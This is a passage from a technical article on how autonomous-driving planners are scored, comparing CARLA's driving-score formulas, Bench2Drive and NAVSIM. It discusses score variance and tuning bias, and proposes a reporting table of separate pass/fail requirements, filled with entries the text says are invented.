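where c is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. For a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route, the two versions give:

| Distance driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
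|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

This car gets its highest score under the old formula by stopping after about two kilometres, but its score under the new formula keeps rising to the end of the route. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

The new formula still gives some odd results. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 / 2 = 50, the same as one that drives half the route without a fault. The first pedestrian collision lowers the score by 50 points, but the tenth lowers it by less than one because the factor has already fallen so far.

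Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed another remedy, which multiplies completion by the penalty factor for an average kilometre. The score then rises in proportion to distance at a constant violation rate. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports this score for CARLA's long validation routes and the official score for shorter ones.

Bench2Drive reduces the problem by using 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazard. It also reports a success rate, the share of routes with a perfect score. Zimmerlin and colleagues' car had an average driving score of 84.2 but a success rate of 67.3%, so it committed a fault or failed to finish on almost a third of its routes.

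### Whether a single score is worth having

A contest needs a single score to rank its entrants. NAVSIM's first contest received 463 entries from 143 teams, too many to rank by discussing five columns of results. An automated search through hundreds of settings also needs one number to maximise. A formula fixed in advance prevents authors from choosing whichever column favours their planner. *NAVSIM* also reports that its weights made little difference in practice, because the top three entries stayed in the same order when all the weights were equal.

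That last check is weaker than it sounds because it covered only three entries and changed the weights without changing which components acted as penalties or which ones the score left out. A gate with limits fixed in advance also produces a ranking and prevents authors from choosing their own column, so a combined score isn't needed for either purpose.

Competition also changes what a score measures. The winning planner in the first NAVSIM contest learned to predict the score's components for many possible trajectories and used the predictions to help choose one. In a later test on the public scenes, it scored 91.3, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser. It may well have driven better, but choosing plans this way improves only what the formula covers, and the 2024 formula didn't cover red lights. *NAVSIM* says that future versions may need to evaluate several objectives separately.

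Small differences in a single score are also easy to overrate. Three training runs of TransFuser scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Two much larger planners, UniAD and PARA-Drive, scored 83.4 and 84.0, so the order of the three planners could change with another round of training. On the CARLA leaderboard, Zimmerlin and colleagues found that resubmitting an identical planner could change its score by more than 1 point. Filtering their training data raised the score from 5.2 to 5.6, which is well within that variation.

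Tuning a planner inflates its best score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a planner, all with a true violation rate of 5%, and tests each one on 60 runs. Each version has a 4.6% chance of showing no violations, so there is a 61% chance that at least one will show none, and the developer will naturally pick that one.

NAVSIM's first version has no standard set of scenes for choosing between versions of a planner, and *S2Planner* recommends making one from separate drives in the training data. On NAVSIM's second version, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* reports the best complete evaluation from each training run, so its figures probably overstate how well a new run would do.

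A single score is reasonable for tuning and a first ranking. For the verdict, an evaluator should run the chosen planner again on conditions not used to choose it, and judge each requirement separately.

### A table for reporting the test

Before the test, the evaluator sets a limit for each requirement and the highest acceptable share of runs that break it. A planner passes a requirement if the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is below that share. It fails if the evidence shows that its true violation rate is above that share, and otherwise the result is undecided. The evaluator then uses return to rank the planners that pass every requirement.

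The entries in the table below are invented, and an evaluator can replace them with their own. They cover 3,000 runs, from random starting positions, of one trained planner that steers the point mass around the pillar. A method with several trained planners needs a table for each, and a planner that takes a cost budget needs a safety column for each budget.

| | Safety | Admissibility | Dynamic consistency | Return |
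|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tested | Outside the pillar, radius 1.2 m | −1 to 1 m/s² in each direction | Position error of 0.02 m per step | None |
| Plan or run | Executed run, checked every 0.01 s | Plans, before any clipping | Plans | Executed run |
| Measure | Violation depth | Greatest excess | Largest one-step position error | Total reward |
| Median run | 0 m | 0 m/s² | 0.006 m | −6 |
| Worst run | 0 m, closest approach 0.03 m | 0.14 m/s² | 0.017 m | −9 |
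| Runs over the limit | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | – |
| 95% upper bound | 0.10% | 0.65% | 0.10% | – |
| Source of the dynamics | Simulator | Not needed | Same simulator | Simulator |

If the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.5%, this planner passes on safety and dynamic consistency. Admissibility is undecided because the planner failed in 12 of 3,000 runs, which is 0.4%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.65%. The evaluator can run more tests, or find out how the motor responds when the limit is exceeded by 0.14 m/s² and decide whether to widen the limit for the next test.
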